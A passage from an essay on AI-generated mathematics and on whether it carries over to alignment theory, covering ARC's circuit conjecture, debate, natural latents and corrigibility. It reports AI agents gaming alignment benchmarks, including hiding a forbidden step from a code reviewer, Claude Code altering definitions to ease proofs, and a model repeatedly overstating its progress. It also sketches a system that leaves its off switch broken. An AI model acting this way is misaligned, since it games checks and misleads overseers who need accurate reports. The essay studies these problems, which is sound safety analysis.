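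AI proofs often make that work harder. Cohn describes many of them as cryptic and full of unnecessary calculations, and calls the result "math slop", even though it may be correct and contain important new ideas. Human proofs often start out this way too, but their authors try to clean them up. Mathematicians have little incentive to clean up someone else's proof, because the work is unpleasant and earns less credit than finding the proof.

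According to The Decoder, Tao thinks AI can get efficiently from a hypothesis to a result without producing the side benefits of human work, such as expertise and a record of dead ends. One of his proposals is to build libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs for people to refine.

### How digestion works

This refining is part of what Tao calls digestion, which means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and placing it in context. Mathematicians have struggled for years to digest some human proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify all of it. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of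 the abc conjecture in number theory, which other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand even though Mochizuki is available to explain it. Human proofs can therefore be opaque too, and a human author cannot always make them clear.

Mathematicians can also digest AI results quickly, as they did with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge's formula proved the conjecture false but did not show where the map came from. Two days later, Tao explained the map as multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one.

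This explanation also shows how the number of points with the same image can change even though the map is invertible near every point. Each linear factor that occurs only once in the resulting cubic corresponds to one starting point, so a typical cubic has three starting points. As two of the factors approach each other, two of the starting points go to infinity, leaving one. A perfect cube has no factor that occurs only once, so no starting point maps to it. For example, no choice of x, y and z produces the point (1/27, 2/3, 2), which corresponds to the cube (s + t/3)³. A later paper went beyond explaining Alpöge's map and recovered it as the first case of a general scheme.

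Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects to treating this as a success for human understanding. He reports that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many of them written with AI, and that Tao's post relayed thoughts he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But readers can check and use Tao's explanation wherever it came from. If a model supplied much of it, the episode suggests that AI can help explain results as well as find them.

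Weinreich's stronger objection is that people understand best what they have written up themselves. On that view, reading a machine's explanation is a poor substitute for working out a proof. But mathematicians can also digest a machine's proof by writing it up themselves. Alon, Bloom and their colleagues, for example, wrote their own simplified version of the unit distance proof, and Bloom and Sawin were soon building on it.

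### Using the answer or using the method

Mathematicians can use a theorem without knowing its proof. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean proof removes that condition, and nobody has to understand the proof to benefit. The Jacobian counterexample likewise refuted the equivalent conjecture about differential operators, regardless of where the map came from. The general scheme, however, depended on the map's structure.

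Knowing only whether a conjecture is true can still change what people try. The simpler refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared a month after the two companies announced theirs, and knowing that a refutation existed may have been enough to start the search. But the answer alone gives little help with other problems. Bastounis and colleagues observe that much of the interest in the Riemann hypothesis comes from the belief that the techniques in a proof would be useful elsewhere.

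An answer can also end a line of work too early. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warns that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has reached its full potential. William Thurston's early theorems had a similar effect on the study of foliations. Cohn offers a counterexample from his own field. He had worked for years on the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions when Maryna Viazovska solved it. Within about a week, the two of them and three others had extended her method to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

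Machines may be able to reuse a method before any person understands it. OpenAI says its staff gave the agents' proof about the Euler equations to the groups working on Navier–Stokes days before outside mathematicians saw either result. If that proof helped, ideas from one machine-made argument were used in another before any person had understood them. OpenAI has not shown how much the proof helped.

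## Can AI pose questions, choose definitions and build theories?

Reusing the method of a proof is still work on a problem that somebody has stated. The evidence about AI is thinnest at the top two levels of the originality scale, new frameworks and new questions. Unproved statements are easy to write down, so a question reaches the top level only if it opens a line of work that nobody was pursuing.

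### Programs that make conjectures

Computers have produced conjectures for decades. Graffiti, a program that dates from the 1980s, generates inequalities between numbers that describe graphs. As *Generative Logic* (2025) explains, each inequality holds for every graph in the program's database, and mathematicians have proved or refuted many of them. One of Graffiti's best-known conjectures is that the average distance between two points of a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

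A later system, TxGraffiti, uses optimization and filters to find inequalities that are new and stronger than similar ones. *In Reverie Together* (2025), an account of the system's first ten years, lists published results in several areas of graph theory, many of which grew out of TxGraffiti's conjectures.

The Ramanujan Machine looks for formulas for constants such as π. It calculates many candidate formulas to high precision and keeps those that match a known constant. One such formula is e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))). Cutting it off after one, two and three fractions gives 2.75, 2.7222 and 2.71875, while e is 2.71828 to five decimal places. Agreement to many digits is good evidence for a formula but doesn't prove it.

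In all these systems, people decide what kind of statement to look for. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with university mathematicians, used a neural network to look for a connection whose form nobody knew. A knot is a closed loop in space. Topologists assign it a whole number called the signature, while geometers measure the space around it, for example by its volume. The team proceeded in four steps:

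1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, so the two had to be related.
2. They tested which measurements affected the prediction most. Three stood out, all describing the shape of the space close to the knot.
3. The mathematicians combined these three into a single new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is about twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume.
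4. They found counterexamples, corrected the statement and proved it. The error is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of another measurement, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space contains a very short loop.

The network showed that there was something to find and roughly where to look. People supplied the definition, the formula and the proof.

Language models can now write conjectures. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes LeanConjecturer, which takes information from Lean's library, prompts a model for new theorem statements, and removes those that don't compile or that an automatic command can prove. The paper's own system, HypothesiX, is meant to imitate a mathematician's intuition and find conjectures without human help.

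Filters like LeanConjecturer's remove easy statements, but a hard statement can still be pointless. Proving that some very distant digit of π is a 7 may be extremely hard, and nobody would learn much from the proof. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier systems, including AlphaEvolve, because they optimize the construction of objects and none of them directly optimizes the choice of problems that mathematicians would consider tasteful.

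### Who asked OpenAI's questions?

The mathematicians cited by Infobae suspected that a model had posed some of the more specific or unexpected questions in OpenAI's October release. The company's public statements neither confirm nor rule this out. According to International Business Times, OpenAI said the problems came from an internal evaluation. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which relays a New York Times report, says OpenAI's team built new test sets of unsolved problems and the published results came from this testing. That suggests people assembled the questions, but they could have used a model to write some of them. OpenAI had already let another AI system write the prompt for the unit distance problem.

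At least some of the questions were well known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 90 solved problems that are on a list of the 500 that AI systems rank as most important in mathematics. The other questions could also have come from the literature, since recent papers contain thousands of narrow conjectures, as the OpenConjecture dataset shows. A model that must either prove or disprove such a conjecture will sometimes disprove one that experts believe.

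Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, while International Business Times cites a report that it published none. Even ten prompts wouldn't show where the rest of the questions came from. Finding out would require a list of all the problems the model attempted and the origin of each. If the model wrote some of the questions, mathematicians would still have to judge whether any opened a new line of work.

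### What made Galois's definition good

The definition at the centre of Galois's theory, one of Klainerman's examples of a framework, shows why such work is hard to score.

The equation (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 has four solutions, √2, −√2, √3 and −√3, and there are 24 ways to rearrange them. Most rearrangements make some true equation about the solutions false. Exchanging √2 and √3, for example, turns (√2)² = 2 into (√3)² = 2. Only four rearrangements keep every true equation with rational coefficients true: exchanging √2 with −√2, exchanging √3 with −√3, doing both, and doing neither. These four make up the equation's Galois group. Galois showed that an equation has solutions in radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on) exactly when one can break its group down, step by step, into pieces where the order of the rearrangements doesn't matter.

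Abel had proved that no single formula in radicals solves every equation of degree five, but not which particular equations can be solved in radicals. Galois's group determines this for each equation. For example, x⁵ − 2 = 0 can be solved in radicals, but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 cannot. The group also explains why formulas exist for degrees two, three and four, since the groups of those equations always break down into cyclic groups. Mathematicians and physicists later used groups of symmetries for purposes unrelated to solving equations.

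A verifier can confirm each of these theorems, but it can't score the definition. A definition is neither true nor false, so Lean checks only that it is well formed. Lean would also accept a definition of the rearrangements that send the largest solution to the second largest, which yields no useful theorems. One could score a definition by how much it shortens existing proofs, but that score would exclude its use in theorems nobody has stated yet. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper was not published until 1846. A program that scored the definition in his lifetime could have counted the theorem about radicals, but not most of what made the definition important.

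### An experiment in finding concepts

Researchers have tried to get around this problem by judging programs against past mathematics. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program starts with a few concepts and develops a theory from them. Earlier programs of this kind include AM (1977), which had 243 hand-written rules of thumb, and HR (2000), which FERMAT generalizes.

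FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover tests the conjectures. For example, the rule Exists turns multiplication into divisibility by defining x to divide y if there is some z with y = x × z. The rule Size can then count a number's divisors, and fixing that count at two gives the prime numbers. But the rules generate a vast number of useless concepts, so the program needs a way to select which concepts to develop.

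The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write short programs that score how interesting a concept is, and improved them with an evolutionary search like FunSearch's. Each program guided FERMAT through one-minute runs and earned a point for every concept or statement it reached on a 180-entry list from an introductory number theory textbook. A similar list for a finite field with 27 elements had 67 entries. EvoAbstract, the researchers' own version of the search, also collected useful pieces of code from good programs into a library that later programs could use.

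| How the program chose what to develop | Starting from zero and "add one" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one attempt (average) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Concepts with the fewest construction steps first | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The scores are the average number of list entries found in a run. The evolved programs led FERMAT from zero and "add one" to addition, multiplication and divisibility, and from basic arithmetic to powers and primes. GPT-4o's unevolved programs did little better than chance because they tended to reward long constructions with many connections. A simple rule of preferring short constructions scored higher than those programs.

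The library of reusable code had no clear benefit. EvoAbstract scored higher than FunSearch from only one of the three starting points, and its results there varied so much between the four searches that the difference means little. EvoAbstract often improved quickly and then stalled because the model kept using the same pieces of code.

Even the best result covers only 13% of the textbook list, and the program had trouble finding the listed conjectures. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what current systems could do. The main limit is that FERMAT rewards a concept only if it is already on the list, so a new definition as good as Galois's would score zero.

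### Can a program learn mathematicians' taste?

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems in Mathlib mathematicians single out. He recorded which ones contributors had marked as main results, which appeared on curated lists such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, and which had a name. He then tried to predict these choices from features of the statement and the proof.

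The prediction ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same area in 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For listed and named theorems, it did so in 83% of cases. A language model that saw only the statements did slightly worse, and combining the two methods gave the best results, between 81% and 87%.

Two findings are surprising. Algebraists, probabilists and other specialists weighed the features similarly, and a single set of weights kept at least 91% of the predictive signal for all three kinds of choice. Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the prediction. This doesn't contradict Thurston's test of reuse, because he was concerned with ways of thinking, while Gangloff counted uses of individual theorems.

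A score like this could partly verify whether a theorem is interesting. But Gangloff tested it only on theorems that someone had already thought worth formalizing, and he did not study definitions. The score also favours theorems with short statements and long, deep proofs. A system trained to maximize it might learn to produce such theorems whether or not they were interesting, just as AlphaEvolve exploited loose scorers. A score learned from past choices may also undervalue an idea that changes what mathematicians care about.

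### Has anyone adopted an AI-made theory?

As of early December 2026, no AI-made body of definitions has clearly become a framework that other mathematicians use. Some AI methods have come part of the way. For example, people reused the random walk from Problem 1196 almost immediately, but it is a technique for one kind of set and uses a standard function.

A stronger candidate is the sieve in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A sieve estimates how many numbers remain after removing those divisible by certain primes, and number theorists can often use a good one on many problems. Leech and colleagues describe this sieve as new and link to a follow-up paper. Four other papers in the same release cite the proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

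There are good reasons not to call the sieve a framework. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is recombination. The four papers in the release came from the same company's model, so they aren't evidence that other mathematicians have adopted the idea, and a single follow-up is very little evidence. The full Riemann proof has since superseded the theorem, so the sieve will remain in use only if people find other uses for it.

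The Riemann proof may eventually provide a better example, because its chain of theta lifts, which plays the role of a derivative, could become a general tool. But Alpöge says the idea was mainly his own, and mathematicians were still trying to understand how the proof works.

The absence of an AI-made framework so soon after these results is weak evidence that AI cannot build theories, since even Galois's theory did not produce a recognized new field for years. Only a week after the October release, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* relayed the complaint that the release had not produced new fields of understanding. Xie's survey likewise found no new foundational theory.

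### Missing ability or missing training?

AI systems may be unable to build theories, or people may not have trained and asked them to do it. Klainerman argues for the first explanation. He asks what training objective could lead to a new theory, and he points out that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking behind them. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this gap in the data, because the model learns from its own attempts. Those attempts still need to be scored, so the problem of choosing an objective is the more serious objection.

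The second explanation fits how people have used the systems. In the Olympiads, First Proof, Bloom's selection and OpenAI's evaluation, the task was to answer stated problems. Most answers to the OpenConjecture problems contained no new definitions, but nobody had requested any. FERMAT's results are also mildly encouraging. Starting from basic arithmetic, it found about five times as many textbook entries after the researchers optimized the choice of concepts.

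Experts disagree about how long the gap will last. Jacob Tsimerman predicts that AI will propose insightful definitions within a few years. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to keep formulating and prioritizing questions even if AI becomes far better at research, although they accept that AI may eventually do this better too.

An experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers would give a current model a field with many scattered results and ask for definitions that organize them. They would mix its proposals with ones by human specialists, hide who wrote which, and have other mathematicians work with them for a year or two. They would then count how often those mathematicians used each definition to prove something not in the original material. The human proposals are needed for comparison because most definitions that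 people make also go unused.

If the model's definitions did as well as the human ones, that would show the model already had the ability but had not been asked to use it. If they did badly, the researchers could train the model in other fields, with a learned measure of interest as the reward, and repeat the test. A large improvement would show that the model had lacked training. Repeated failure under several such measures would favour Klainerman's view, though it could also mean that nobody had yet found the right thing to reward.

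## What kind of insight does alignment theory lack?

Missing definitions hold up much of alignment theory, but some of its problems are further along than others. They fall into three classes:

- Some have an exact statement that awaits proof or refutation.
- Some have a formal setting, but researchers disagree about which theorem to prove in it.
- Some have no agreed formalization, so nobody can yet say what would count as a solution.

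### An exact conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does, even if no person could follow the explanation. That goal assumes such explanations exist. Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be some explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

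The conjecture concerns circuits of logic gates that turn one string of 3n bits into another. The circuits are reversible, meaning that one can always recover the input from the output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V that runs in polynomial time, receives a circuit C and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

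- Whenever P(C) is true, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of the random reversible circuits for which P(C) is false, no advice makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n bits into groups of three and applies a randomly chosen reversible gate to each.

P(C) would be a coincidence if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all strings. Each of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros would then have a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is less than 1 in 10^444. Yet some circuits do have the property, such as the one that flips every bit. ARC proposes that every such circuit has some structure that explains the property, and that the advice can describe that structure.

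ARC discarded two earlier versions. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always output 1. But a verifier could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output almost everywhere, so there was no coincidence to explain. The other version was about circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. The verifier could no longer succeed by sampling, but the problem with random circuits remained until ARC switched to reversible ones.

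ARC's original wording of the second condition covered 99% of all random circuits. The wording above comes from *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which proves that the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks it very likely that only a tiny fraction of random circuits satisfy P, and says the two wordings are equivalent if so.

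The conjecture is stated exactly, but it is still hard to settle. If its second condition covered 100% of the circuits for which P is false, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The actual conjecture is weaker, so it follows from NP = coNP. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, which is another Millennium Prize Problem. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck.

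More realistic goals are to refute the conjecture under a standard assumption or to propose a particular verifier that looks convincing. Such a verifier would amount to a formal language for explanations, which could count as a new framework on the six-level scale. Lean might never be able to confirm that the verifier works.

### An open question about debate

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who can check only small steps. Suppose they disagree about the result of a million-step computation. One states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this within the disputed half, and after about 20 rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. If both know the whole computation and play perfectly, the one with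 the right answer wins.

The open question is whether training produces such players. A game can have an honest best strategy that practical training never reaches. To turn this question into a precise conjecture, someone has to choose assumptions about training that are simple enough for a proof and realistic enough for the result to matter.

### Heuristic estimators

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic estimators in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it, and return a best guess. It would treat things as independent until an argument showed a connection between them.

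The calculation for random circuits is a guess of this kind. Suppose someone points out that a particular circuit doesn't use its first n input bits. Then only 2ⁿ inputs differ in a way that matters, and the chance that P holds rises from e^(−2ⁿ) to about 1/e, or 37%. This observation doesn't settle whether P holds, but a good estimator should take it into account.

It is less clear which general rules an estimator should obey. ARC's recent work relies on the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* describes this as the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the underlying structure can estimate it at least as well. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this principle and similar ideas have produced many concrete technical problems.

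Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, solved one of these problems. They estimate the average output of a simple neural network without running any inputs through it:

1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its averages, its correlations and, if more accuracy is needed, some numbers that measure how far it departs from a bell curve.
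2. Work out how each layer of the network changes these numbers, using a series approximation for the nonlinear part.
3. Read off the average at the last layer.

For example, if a single neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

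For a small enough target error ε, the best of these methods takes time proportional to w/ε² on a network with w neurons per layer, while sampling takes time proportional to w²/ε². In experiments the methods sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100, and their advantage grew for rarer events. Rare events matter for safety because a million test runs would probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. But the networks in these experiments had random weights, and ARC is concerned with trained networks.

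The relevance of the circuit conjecture is also in dispute. One critic replied that ARC should show that the conjecture implies the result ARC wants about neural networks, and sketched a version about language models instead. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says he thinks it very likely that explanations exist, but less likely than not that finding them will be tractable. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

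### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make identical predictions about the world but use different internal concepts, and ask when one agent's concepts can be translated into the other's. This matters for alignment because an AI system may not share the concepts people use to express what they want.

The example in *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* is a biased die. Let X be the first 1,000 rolls, Y the next 1,000, and Λ the die's bias. Then Λ is a natural latent because it approximately satisfies two kinds of condition:

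- Mediation: once one knows Λ, X gives almost no further information about Y. In symbols, I(X;Y|Λ) is close to zero.
- Redundancy: once one knows Y, X gives almost no further information about Λ, and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. In symbols, I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X) are close to zero.

These conditions define a stochastic natural latent, which may include irrelevant noise, such as an unrelated coin toss combined with the bias. A deterministic natural latent must meet a stricter redundancy condition, which excludes the coin toss because X alone and Y alone must each nearly determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with an error larger by at most a constant factor.

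In August 2025 they published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, after about four months of work. It transformed a stochastic latent into a deterministic one in steps that were each supposed to increase the error by a small multiple. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe studying the proof for about 20 hours before finding that one step could increase the error without limit. They still believed the conjecture, because the largest ratio they could find numerically was about 1.82, and they suggested an automated prover might settle it within a year or two.

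There is more than one way to state the theorem. The simplest version compares the sum of the three errors for each kind of latent. One researcher wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must do at least as well on mediation and only its redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. A pair of coins shows that this is false:

- X is a fair coin, and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability q, where q is below 1/2. Let h be the uncertainty that remains about X once one knows Y.
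- The stochastic latent reveals X with probability λ and otherwise reveals nothing. Its total redundancy error is λh.
- A deterministic latent that never varies fails the mediation requirement, because it reveals nothing about X or Y. Any other deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least h.
- The ratio is therefore at least 1/λ. With λ = 1/100, the deterministic latent is 100 times worse, and smaller values of λ make the ratio as large as one likes.

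The sum version avoids this problem because a latent can do worse on mediation if it does better on redundancy. Giving mediation a different weight in the sum might also fix the problem.

### Goals and corrigibility

Some central ideas in alignment don't yet have a formal setting in which to find such a counterexample. One is the idea that a system has a goal. Every system has a goal under a natural definition, which requires only that its behaviour get the highest possible score under some scoring rule, because one can choose a rule that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. A stone would have the goal of lying where it is, even if only simple rules were allowed, because a rule that rewards staying put is about as simple as a rule can be.

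Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, including being switched off. One proposal is to make a system indifferent to its off switch. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing its task, and if someone switches it off first, it gets a bonus that brings its score to 10. It then has no reason to resist being switched off. But suppose the wire to the switch breaks and the system would lose 1 point by repairing it. It would score 9 with the repair and 10 without, so it leaves the wire broken.

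One could add a reward for keeping the switch in working order. The system might then maintain it perfectly while persuading people never to use it. Ruling that out requires defining improper persuasion, which is at least as hard as defining corrigibility.

The Manifund funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, by a researcher trained as a mathematician, says theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. It adds that researchers have no good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. This is one person's assessment, but it is more credible because it weakens the case for the proposed project, which would use AI systems to prove existing statements.

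### What AI has contributed so far

There are few publicly known AI contributions to these problems. The clearest success concerns the conjecture about natural latents. In August 2026, a year after the failed proof, Lorell announced a Lean proof of the sum version, which he had produced in about a month with language models. The proof shows that the deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic error. Other people then used models to improve and extend the result.

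| Result | What AI supplied | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of at most 1,771 | Help with the proof and its formalization; the source of the key idea is not public | The definitions, the conjecture and a month of direction by Lorell |
| A factor of at most 698 | The improved bound, by Claude Fable | The choice of target |
| The counterexample with two coins | The counterexample and suggested repairs, by Claude Opus 5 | The version to be tested |
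| A bound for more than two variables | Most of the proof, by GPT-5.6 | The choice of generalisation and a correction to its target |

Contributors later proved in Lean that a factor below 7 is enough. A computer calculation outside Lean indicates that the best factor is above 2, so the numerical estimate of about 1.82 was misleading.

There is good evidence that the original proof settles the right question. Another researcher had formalized the conjecture by hand before the proof appeared, and a short addition to Lorell's code proved that version too. The result for more than two variables shows how easily a formal proof can establish something other than what was intended. Its author had read the formal definitions and was happy with them, but then noticed that the theorem covered a weaker kind of natural latent than he intended. He later extended the theorem.

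One person had spent about three weeks trying unsuccessfully to get Claude Fable to prove the same result. The model found and repaired flaws dozens of times and kept predicting that it was nearly finished, until he gave up.

It is too early to place Lorell's proof on the six-level scale. When he announced it, he had not closely studied how it worked, and he hoped a simpler proof would provide some insight. One of the people who improved the result said he did not think the problem was particularly important for the wider research programme. People had supplied both the question and the definitions that the AI systems worked with.

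Elsewhere the evidence is mostly about how people use AI. *Returning to ARC* says ARC's researchers rely on extensive AI assistance, but it does not credit a particular theorem to a model. It also warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term. The researcher behind the Manifund proposal has seen Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, so he plans to write all the definitions and statements himself. Resolution, a new organisation with founders from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, plans to automate much of its work on alignment theory. Its founders say current models lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove.

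### Alignment work with a measurable target

AI systems have done much better on alignment problems for which people had already built a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures of small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and shared the results.

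The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, they measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen.

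The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The people proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, so this does not show that the agents are better researchers. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which makes it look better than it is because the scores are noisy. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

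Agents can also cheat on a measurable target. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code.

The paper's term "well-characterized" describes the result better than the blog version's broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, because people had already decided what counted as deception or flattery and how to measure it. The paper contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not say. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such tasks could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice,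 even if no system is trying to sabotage the work.

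## Does success in mathematics carry over to alignment theory?

AI systems have done best where a test separates good work from bad, whether the task was to prove a theorem or to make a small model less deceptive. Much of alignment theory has no such test. Where a test does exist, passing it can reflect a real improvement. Anthropic reports, for example, that the best training method its agents found for small models also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

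*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, April 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. "Normal science", in which Carlsmith includes mathematics, takes more judgement, but experiments or formal methods settle most disputes. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. The results of 2026 therefore count as successes in normal science, and the question is how much they reveal about conceptual research. They are a fair test of Carlsmith's views and of the opposing arguments of Jan Leike and John Wentworth, which date from 2022 and 2023, because all three wrote before the results came out.

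### Reasons to expect transfer

The unit distance refutation is good evidence that mathematical success can come from a general ability. According to The Washington Post (2026), Sébastien Bubeck said the refutation came from a general model that OpenAI had not fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. He did not say how much mathematics its general training included. Carlsmith thinks developers may automate hard-to-judge work by training AI systems on tasks with clear metrics until their general abilities carry over. But this might require much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme, that is, to pursue a hidden goal while misleading their overseers.

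AI systems also connect distant fields, which should help in alignment theory because it borrows from complexity theory, statistics and game theory. The unit distance proof, for example, applied number theory to plane geometry. In that case, though, it was already clear from Erdős's question what the connection had to achieve. ARC also borrowed from elsewhere when it moved to reversible circuits, which researchers already suspected behave like random shuffles. People made that connection because they knew what was wrong with the earlier versions of the conjecture.

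Skill at refutation may carry over best from mathematics to alignment theory. Alignment theorists often make progress by finding flaws in proposals, as when someone notices that a system indifferent to its off switch has no reason to repair the switch's broken wire. A reader can check that objection in a minute without formal definitions. AI models readily refute mathematical conjectures, although some of their counterexamples to randomly chosen conjectures only exploited careless wording. Such counterexamples disappoint mathematicians, but finding similar loopholes in an alignment proposal can be what a theorist needs, since a capable AI system might exploit them. However, refuting flawed proposals doesn't by itself produce one that works.

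When proofs are easier to produce, researchers can test a definition faster by checking whether the expected theorems follow from it and whether anything absurd satisfies it. Using language models, Lorell produced a correct proof about natural latents in much less time than the earlier, faulty one had taken, though by then he knew the problem well.

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* expected AI progress in mathematics to bring large gains in alignment theory. It forecast that models would write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months, and urged theorists to spend the two or three months before then preparing to use them. AI systems can now prove open conjectures in Lean, but few public alignment results have followed. This suggests that alignment theory lacked more than proofs, although the field is small and has had little time to adapt.

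### Well-prepared problems and plentiful data

People had specified the famous mathematical problems very well. Fefferman's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, settled in advance what would count as a solution. In a February roundup of research, Anthropic (2026) stresses the First Proof organisers' point that most research consists of working out what the question is.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers finding the right formalization of a concern the main bottleneck in alignment. He thinks AI can help brainstorm formalizations but can't replace human judgement about whether they capture the original concern. In March 2026, he expected this to stay true for at least 18 months, until about September 2027.

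However, part of this preparation is mathematics. ARC's first version of the circuit conjecture had a flaw that a current model might well have found in minutes. Models that find such flaws would help theorists discard bad formalizations sooner, but theorists would still need good ones to replace them.

Mathematics also has an advantage in training data. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. But mathematics didn't have enough formal data either, and AlphaProof's developers had to create most of the statements it practised on. Carlsmith suggests that researchers could create practice tasks for conceptual work too, by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, asking models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended, or building a simulated civilisation and having models predict its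 future. These exercises would train a system to find errors and make predictions, but they wouldn't reward it for coming up with a good new definition.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) says that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it, including in alignment research. He also says that people only need to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve every alignment problem.

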